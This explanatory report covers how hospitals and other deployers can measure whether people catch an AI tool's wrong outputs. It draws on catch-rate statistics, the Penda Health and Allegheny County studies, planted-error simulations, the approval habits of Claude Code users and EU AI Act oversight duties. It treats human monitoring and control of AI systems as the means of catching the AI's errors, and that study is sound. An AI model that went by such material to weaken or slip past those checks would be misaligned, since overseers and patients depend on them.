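If doctors' true catch rate were 95% or lower, they would catch 59 out of 59 wrong outputs less than 5% of the time. A hospital whose doctors catch all 59 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%.

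At a 2% error rate, the hospital has to review 2,950 randomly chosen cases to find 59 wrong outputs on average (59 / 0.02). Because the number found varies by chance, it would have to review about 3,600 to be 95% sure of finding at least 59. If two pharmacists each spend ten minutes on every case, even 2,950 cases will take almost 1,000 hours of their combined time.

A single miss among the 59 is enough to fail the test. The hospital can allow for some misses, but it then needs more wrong outputs to reach the same confidence:

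| Misses allowed | Wrong outputs needed | Cases to review at a 2% error rate | Chance of passing if doctors really catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 9,050 | 96% |

The smallest test is a poor choice because doctors who catch 99% of wrong outputs would still fail it 45% of the time. Doctors who catch exactly 95% would nearly always fail all four tests, so a hospital is unlikely to prove the claim unless its doctors catch considerably more wrong outputs than the claim requires.

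Refuting the claim takes much less work. If doctors catch 60% of wrong outputs, they will miss about four of the first ten. If they caught 95%, they would miss four or more out of ten only about once in a thousand tests. The hospital could therefore expect to reject the claim after reviewing about 500 cases, so it makes sense to start with a review of that size.

### Looking where errors are likely

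Pharmacists can find more errors for the same effort by reviewing more of the cases in which they expect them. Suppose 10,000 of the invented tool's 100,000 recommendations use an old kidney result, and these contain all 1,000 subtle errors. The other 90,000 contain the 1,000 obvious ones. The pharmacists review one in ten of the first group and one in fifty of the rest:

| Group | Cases reviewed | Wrong doses found | Caught by doctors | Weight |
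|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old kidney result | 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| All others | 1,800 | 20 | 19 | 50 |

They find 120 wrong doses, whereas a random sample of 2,800 cases would contain about 56. Doctors caught 44 of the 120, or 37%, but this figure is too low for the hospital as a whole because the sample contains far too many subtle errors. To correct it, the hospital multiplies each count by its weight, which is the number of recommendations in the group divided by the number reviewed:

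catch rate = (25 × 10 + 19 × 50) / (100 × 10 + 20 × 50) = 1,200 / 2,000 = 60%

The weighted figure is less precise than a sample of 120 might suggest. One more miss would lower it by 2.5 percentage points if the error were obvious, but by half a point if it were subtle. The pharmacists should therefore not cut the number of obvious errors in the sample too far.

The pharmacists should review both accepted and overridden doses, because weights can't make up for a group that nobody sampled. If they reviewed only accepted doses, every wrong dose they found would be a miss, and if they reviewed only overrides, every one would be a catch. They should also judge each dose before they learn whether the doctor accepted it, since knowing that a colleague accepted a dose may make it look more reasonable.

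### Expert review at Penda Health

The later randomised trial at Penda included a review of this kind. Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, where 52 clinical officers had the AI Consult tool and 51 did not. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.

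Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The paper's text doesn't break these figures down by the quality of the alert, but the counts in its flow diagram do:

| Panel's view of the alert | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

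Clinicians rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts outright, a catch rate of 40%. The rate rises to 79% if they left out the unsafe part of every alert they partly followed. Allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 88% even under this more generous assumption. A hospital should decide before its own review whether partly following an alert can count as a catch, because that choice nearly doubles the rate here.

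Clinicians showed some ability to tell safe alerts from unsafe ones. They rejected 40% of the unsafe alerts and 22% of the safe ones.

The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' responses (71.6%) unjustified. In 701 of these, the clinician had followed the alert only partly or not at all, so the panel was mainly criticizing clinicians for neglecting good advice rather than for over-relying on the alerts. It may have been too strict in some cases, since a clinician can have a sound reason for leaving out part of the advice and not write it down.

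The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often clinicians noticed a problem the tool missed. Such problems were probably common, because in the earlier Penda study Korom and colleagues found treatment errors in about a third of visits where the treatment alert ended on green. The panel would have needed a sample of visits without a red alert to measure how often clinicians caught them.

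The trial's main result doesn't fill the gap. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and receiving an inappropriate prescription. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. With about a hundred failures in each group, it could easily miss a few patients harmed by unsafe alerts. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

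An earlier review at Penda, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), sampled all kinds of advice from a version of the tool that clinicians consulted by pressing a button. Physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,469 of these consultations with the tool from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. The catch rate was therefore 42%, or at most 78% if partial adoption counts as a catch. The later trial produced very similar figures, although it used a different version of the tool and a different sampling method.

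The paper concludes that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). That comparison is weaker than it looks because, in many of the most serious cases, the tool had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. The clinician could "adopt" that advice by changing nothing, but usually had to change the plan to benefit from good advice. The endorsed mistakes still count as misses in a catch rate, but they are poor evidence that the tool misled clinicians.

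The review's results also depended heavily on the reviewers. A single physician accounted for 10 of the 37 cases with a major safety concern, and a later audit found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. The reviewers saw only the written record. A hospital can get a better reference answer by having a second clinician examine the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a similar tool at two Nigerian clinics. This costs more per case, so it best suits a small sample.

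### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving calls to its child-protection hotline a risk score from 1 to 20, which staff saw before deciding whether to investigate. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong, mainly because database queries had returned zero for parts of a family's record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with recalculated ones for 11,802 calls. Showing staff wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical, so the accident offered a rare chance to see how they responded.

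The software flagged a call for investigation if the score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged call. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they were only slightly less likely to follow a mistaken flag than flags overall.

Staff did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations into calls whose score was too low led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the investigations into the others. This supports the staff's judgement, but selective labels limit the evidence, because the county doesn't know whether the calls it didn't investigate would have led to an offer of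 services.

The working conditions made errors unusually easy to catch. Staff could look up the family's correct history in a separate system, and many had learned the job before the score existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that staff spent 25 to 35 minutes on a typical call. By comparison, the doctor in the invented hospital has 22.5 seconds for each recommendation if she checks them all.

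In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from the tool's own corrected score, which is a weak reference answer. A family that the software flagged by mistake may still have needed an investigation because of what the caller reported. Most of the errors were also small.

The fault did not affect families at random either. A query that wrongly returns zero changes the score only if the family has a record, and that record might worry staff whatever score they see. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova acknowledge this problem in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later paper with the same main title, and their regression results show a sign of it. Among calls with the same corrected score and the right flag, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. Seeing a lower score can hardly have made staff more worried, so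 the affected families probably differed in other ways. Some apparent corrections may be decisions that staff would have made without any score.

The outcome for the children is the same whether staff noticed the error or ignored the score, but a county needs to know which happened to judge whether the safeguard will last. New staff who have always worked with the score may learn to start from it and spend less time on the family's history.

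Cheng and Chouldechova looked for this among 76 staff. Eleven had substantial experience from before and after the tool arrived, 16 had joined later and 49 were temporary. Newer staff followed the displayed score more closely, but there was no evidence that they were worse at compensating for wrong scores. With so few people in the two permanent groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also couldn't establish whose decisions were better, because the county had no good record of which children had really been at risk.

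### Planting errors in a simulation

A hospital can plant wrong doses in a training copy of the prescribing system that contains invented patients, since it can't wait for a suitable fault to occur on its own. It shouldn't plant them in live prescribing, where any that doctors missed would reach patients. Earlier tests of this kind had mixed results. Doctors stopped 83% of the extreme doses in the 2025 simulation with the AI Clinician, but most physicians missed significant mistakes in a test with AI-drafted replies to patients.

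The hardest choice is how many errors to plant. If 2% of the simulated recommendations are wrong, which is the invented tool's error rate on the ward, doctors must write 2,950 prescriptions to see 59 errors. If a third are wrong, as in the AI Clinician simulation, 177 prescriptions are enough, but doctors will soon distrust the tool and check its recommendations far more carefully than they do on the ward.

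One compromise is to plant a single error for each doctor. The invented hospital could ask 59 doctors to write 20 prescriptions each, with the wrong recommendation near the end. The error rate would be 5%, and no doctor would be on guard from catching an earlier planted error. Each doctor would also contribute only one result, so a few careless doctors couldn't dominate the total. At about 80 seconds per prescription, the time doctors took in an earlier on-screen experiment, a session would last less than half an hour.

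The kinds of errors planted can affect the result as much as the number planted. Researchers need errors that nobody can dispute, so they are tempted to use tenfold overdoses and leave out the plausible but wrong doses that account for most misses. The hospital should copy its planted errors from those that pharmacists found in live cases, in the same proportions. If it plants a larger share of subtle errors than the tool makes, it can correct the result with the same kind of weights as in a targeted review.

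The sessions should also include some of the interruptions and time pressure of a real shift, or the catch rate will probably be higher than in practice. The effect of knowing that the patients are invented is harder to predict. Some doctors will take less care because nobody can come to harm, and others will take more because they know it is a test.

### Watching people decide

A review or simulation can show that doctors missed an error without showing why. Direct observation can help explain it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed videos of meetings where teams of social workers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The recordings came from a randomised trial, separate from the one by Grimon and Mills, in which some teams had access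 to a risk score from 1 to 20. The researchers filmed 52 meetings and could use 41 of the recordings, which covered 207 reports.

Teams with access to the score looked at it after their initial discussion, and it changed only two decisions. In one case, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, one member urged the others to reconsider, since nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other case, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report about the same child. The rate of two in 207 understates how often seeing a score changed a decision, because only some teams could see the scores.

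The transcripts are more useful for seeing how teams treated the other scores. When a score matched their view, teams acknowledged it and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question such a score. These teams would therefore be unlikely to catch a wrong score that matched their mistake. They found mid-range scores uninformative, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

Teams usually explained away scores that contradicted their view. They reasoned that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or didn't account for the current situation. They were right about the second point, because the tool didn't use the new report. But some workers also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool didn't use criminal records.

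The transcripts suggest that the team would often have overridden a high score even if the score had been right. A reviewer who saw the override in the log and later found that the score was wrong would still count it as a catch. People who reject nearly all advice that contradicts them will catch many wrong outputs, but they will also lose most of the benefit of correct ones.

The trial found modest effects. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. This is consistent with the two changed decisions, which both led to more scrutiny.

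Interviews and think-aloud sessions can explain individual misses at the invented hospital, but both can distort what doctors say or do. If a pharmacist interviews a doctor about a wrong dose she accepted, the doctor may remember a check she never made. The pharmacist should ask within a day or two what she remembers looking at, and only then reveal that the dose was wrong. A doctor who thinks aloud as she works doesn't have to rely on memory, but explaining each step may lead her to make a check she normally skips. Thinking aloud is better for finding out how errors get past people than for counting how often they do.

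Eye-tracking has the same limits as a log of opened results. It can show that a doctor never looked at the date of the kidney result, but if she did look, it can't show whether she took it in. The equipment also loses data, as it did for half of the doctors in the AI Clinician simulation.

One objection to all of these methods is that people behave differently when they are watched. The Douglas County workers knew about the research, and one told a colleague, "Yes, this is why they're watching us." Eiermann and colleagues reply that the workers did not know the research questions and chatted freely about their personal lives, which is some reassurance that they weren't guarding every word. The workers may still have discussed the score more than usual because they knew researchers were interested in it, or tried harder to show independent judgement.

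A hospital can check whether being observed changes doctors' behaviour by comparing its logs from observed and unobserved shifts. If doctors override twice as many recommendations while a researcher is present, their behaviour on those shifts is not typical. A review of past cases largely avoids the problem, since the doctors made their decisions before anyone selected the cases.

Being watched probably makes most doctors more careful, so misses under observation are stronger evidence than catches. If doctors catch only 80% of 59 planted errors with a researcher beside them, the hospital can reject the claim that they catch 95%. Even if they catch all 59, the hospital needs to review live cases from unobserved shifts.

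## Keeping the assumption under review after release

Suppose pharmacists at the invented hospital review 3,000 random recommendations from the dosing tool's first year and find 60 dangerous ones, of which doctors caught 48. The catch rate is 80%, better than the 60% in earlier illustrations but well below the 95% assumed in the safety analysis. If the true catch rate were 95%, fewer than one in 20,000 such reviews would find 12 or more misses among 60 dangerous recommendations. The hospital can therefore reject the assumption and has to change the analysis.

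### Putting the result into the safety analysis

In the fault tree, the chance that a doctor misses a dangerous dose rises from 5% to 20%:

P(harm) = 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004

The hospital should now expect 400 dangerous doses a year to reach patients instead of 100. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 68% to 88%, which gives a range of about 240 to 640 doses if the tool's 2% error rate is exact. Allowing for chance in the error rate as well widens the range to about 210 to 700. Even the low end is about twice what the hospital agreed to accept, so it should act before it collects more data.

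It could simply write 80% into the safety case in place of 95%. The document would then be accurate, but somebody with the authority to do so would have to accept 400 wrong doses a year. Otherwise the hospital has five main options, and each depends on a new claim that it has to test:

| Response | Example at the invented hospital | What the hospital must show |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Display the date of the kidney result beside the dose | Doctors catch at least 95%, or the error rate falls to 0.5% and they still catch 80% |
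| Narrower use | Give no recommendation if the kidney result is old | At most 100 dangerous doses a year still get through, and doctors do no worse alone in the excluded cases |
| Second check | A pharmacist reviews every signed dose | Pharmacists stop at least 75% of the dangerous doses that doctors miss |
| Fewer outputs | Show the tool's dose only if the doctor has entered a different one | At most 100 dangerous doses a year get through, including those where doctor and tool made the same mistake |
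| Withdrawal | Switch the tool off | Patients receive fewer dangerous doses without it |

Narrowing the tool's use looks promising if most misses come from one type of case. Suppose 30 of the 60 errors came from old kidney results, and those 30 included 10 of the 12 misses. Doctors then missed only two of the other 30 errors, which would amount to 67 wrong doses a year. But with only 30 errors to go on, the true figure could be as high as 220, so the hospital would need a larger sample before claiming it had met its limit.

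A second check is easy to overrate. Pharmacists who catch 90% of all dangerous doses may catch a far smaller share of those a doctor has missed, because these are probably harder to spot. At 90 seconds each, 100,000 checks a year would also take 2,500 hours, and doctors might check less once they knew a pharmacist would check after them.

Doctors would have more time to check the tool's recommendations if it showed only those that differed from the dose they had chosen. In shadow mode, doctors and the tool chose the same dose in 85% of cases, so a doctor would see about 12 recommendations in a shift instead of 80, and could check them all in 18 minutes.

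A decision to withdraw a tool also needs evidence, because the tool may prevent more mistakes than it causes. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an endoscopy unit at Stanford that had such evidence from a three-month trial of software that marks possible polyps. Doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 40.1% of colonoscopies with the software and 41.8% without it. The unit did not continue using the software.

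### Why reliance drifts

The catch rate may fall again after a redesign raises it to 95%. A doctor who sees one correct dose after another has good reason to check the next one less carefully. She also learns only from the errors she notices, so if she checks less, she finds fewer errors and the tool seems to have improved.

A model update can make a doctor's experience with the tool misleading. Suppose doctors have learned to be suspicious of doses based on old kidney results, and a new version corrects those but mishandles patients' weights. The doctors will be checking for the old error rather than the new one. Staff who join later may never have prescribed without the tool, so they may have no dose of their own in mind to compare with the tool's. Checking also takes time, so if a busy winter cuts a doctor's free time from 30 minutes a shift to 15, she can properly check 10 recommendations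 instead of 20.

Doctors may also lose the skill they need to recognise an error. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. Whether doctors had the software depended on the date, so they still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

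This was a before-and-after comparison, and the later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remain. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

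Haste could also account for some of the fall, if the doctors were seeing many more patients after the software arrived. The same doctors did 795 of the study's included colonoscopies before it arrived and 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

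| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower after the software was removed than before it was introduced, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This interval is compatible with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the 31% fall in the odds that Budzyń and colleagues estimated. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but it nearly vanished after adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three of them, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

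The evidence that doctors lose skill comes from one observational study, and a prospective trial suggests the opposite. Neither study measured whether doctors caught the software's mistakes. The invented hospital can't settle the question from these colonoscopy studies, so it should test its own doctors with the tool switched off.

### How approval habits change with experience

Changes in oversight are documented in more detail for programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands. By default, it originally asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an Anthropic study from early 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the study by jc-aiwiki puts the figure above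 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. These users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Experienced users seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, so the figures don't prove that individuals changed their behavior.

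Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

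Anthropic published this result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated and weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% within a session is a good reason to record how many outputs a user has seen before an error appears.

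The percentages themselves don't carry over to the invented hospital, because approving an agent's action differs from taking advice. When a user approves a permission prompt, the software acts immediately. A doctor who receives a recommended dose still has to decide on the treatment and sign for it, and she may already have had a dose in mind.

Changes in settings can also look like changes in behaviour. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so the 97% figure covers only the prompts that remained. In August 2026 the automatic check became the default on several plans. Approval figures could shift sharply across that month even if no user had become more or less careful.

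### A monitoring plan

The hypothetical hospital can combine frequent, easily collected indicators from the log with a smaller number of expert judgements. For the thresholds below, we assume that a redesign has raised the catch rate to 95%.

| Indicator | How often | Split by | What triggers a case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Monthly | Ward, shift, seniority, tool version | Below 1.9%, or a quarter lower than in the first three months |
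| Share of doses signed within five seconds | Monthly | Ward, shift, seniority | A rise of ten percentage points |
| Share of old kidney results that doctors open | Monthly | Ward, shift, drug | A fall of one fifth |
| Misses among 250 randomly chosen recommendations | Monthly | Obvious and subtle errors | Two or more |
| Dangerous recommendations in the same reviews | Quarterly | Drug, tool version | 24 or more among 750 (15 expected) |
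| Reports of harm or near misses | As they arrive | Drug, type of error | Any report of a dangerous dose that the tool recommended |
| Doctors' doses in a simulation without the tool | Yearly | Seniority, time spent using the tool | Clearly more dangerous doses than before launch |

The log indicators cover every ward and can change within weeks. In a case review, pharmacists read a sample of recent prescriptions from the affected group and talk to some of the doctors. They may find a harmless cause for a change in the indicators, such as a new screen that shows the kidney result without a click.

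The monthly sample of 250 contains five dangerous recommendations on average. If doctors catch 95% of them, they will miss two or more in a month by chance about once in three years. If the catch rate has fallen to 80%, they will miss two or more in about one month in four, so the hospital would typically need about four months to notice the drop. It can shorten the delay by reviewing more cases.

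Splitting the results by ward creates false alarms. With 20 wards and monthly checks, the hospital makes 240 comparisons a year for each indicator, so a threshold that is crossed by chance 1% of the time will produce two or three false alarms a year. The hospital should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to read cases, not as proof of a problem. Small groups also need results pooled over a longer period, because a monthly catch rate isn't meaningful for a ward with one dangerous recommendation a month.

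Some changes call for a new measurement even if every indicator looks normal:

- a new model version, prompt or source of patient data
- a new screen layout or default setting
- use for new drugs, wards or types of patient
- a large intake of new staff, or a cut in staffing
- the addition or removal of a later check, such as a pharmacist's review

Before an update, the hospital can run the previous month's 8,300 or so prescriptions through the old and new versions and have pharmacists judge only those where the recommended dose differs. This takes little work and shows which errors the update removes and which it introduces. It doesn't show whether doctors will notice the new errors, so the hospital also needs to test doctors in a simulation that includes them.

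### Why a more accurate tool gives less evidence

As a tool improves, it makes fewer mistakes, leaving fewer from which to estimate the catch rate. The table shows how many randomly chosen cases the invented hospital would need to review to find 60 dangerous recommendations, and what catch rate would keep wrong doses at 100 a year.

| Error rate | Dangerous recommendations a year | Catch rate needed | Cases to review for 60 errors |
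|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 90% | 6,000 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 80% | 12,000 |
| 0.2% | 200 | 50% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0% | 60,000 |

At an error rate of 0.2%, two pharmacists spending ten minutes each on every case would need a total of 10,000 hours. But the safety claim is also much easier to meet at this error rate, and the hospital can test it without knowing the catch rate, by counting the dangerous doses that reached patients. If it finds none in about 3,000 random cases, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 in 100,000 get through. The required number of cases is the same at any error rate.

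This test covers only the tool as it worked during the review. A database fault could suddenly make 5% of recommendations dangerous, much as a fault once corrupted risk scores in Allegheny County. Patients would then depend on doctors who had hardly seen an error in months, and the hospital wouldn't know how many of the dangerous recommendations those doctors would catch. The practical way to find out is to plant errors in a simulation, which becomes more useful as real errors become rarer.

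### Who holds the evidence

The developer of a tool and the organisation that uses it usually hold different parts of the evidence. The developer can see outputs, clicks and version changes across all its customers. It may know that acceptance rose everywhere after an update, but not which doses were right or what happened to the patients. The hospital has the prescriptions, the full records and the outcomes, but it sees only its own cases and may not hear about an update unless its contract requires the developer to announce it.

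More detailed telemetry doesn't close this gap. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. It used a model to judge from the transcripts whether each session succeeded, and looked for signs such as passing tests. The researchers state that they "do not observe users' real-world outcomes" and can't tell whether people later used the code or threw it away.

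Exchanging evidence would help both hospitals and developers. An error that occurs twice a year in each of 30 hospitals looks like bad luck in any one of them, but a developer that receives all 60 cases can find the cause. The invented hospital should therefore send the developer its reviewed misses, with the patients' identities removed, and report that doctors caught 80% rather than the assumed 95%, because other hospitals may be relying on the same assumption.

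### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, who use them at work. The main duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A dosing tool that counts as a high-risk medical device would fall under the later date.

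Tools already on the market by then are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission can also limit some duties, including oversight and logging, for products such as medical devices where other EU law gives equal protection.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Users must be able to interpret an output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. In the invented hospital, for example, a doctor can be fully aware of automation bias and still have only 30 minutes for two hours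 of checks. The Digital Omnibus also softened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff's learning, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Under *Article 12*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, a high-risk system must be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. The article lists specific events only for certain biometric systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are inadequate, and proposes recording points of oversight and who made the final decision. Those records would make reliance easier to study.

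Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's text, requires them to collect and analyse performance data, which "may be provided by deployers", and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

None of these articles requires anyone to measure reliance or a catch rate. Article 72 comes closest, because a provider has to evaluate whether people can still oversee the system effectively, and a measured catch rate would be good evidence of that. A provider could also try to satisfy the article with design documents and usage data, though the template could require more.

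*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, gives deployers their own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines the term, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A hospital that has measured 400 wrong doses a year might therefore have to stop using its tool, while one that never measured anything could continue. A provider can reduce this imbalance by including a test of the catch rate in its instructions, because deployers would then have to run the test as part of their monitoring.

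Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. The invented hospital plans to compare each month with the first three months after launch, so it would have to keep the logs from those three months for longer, as far as data protection law allows.
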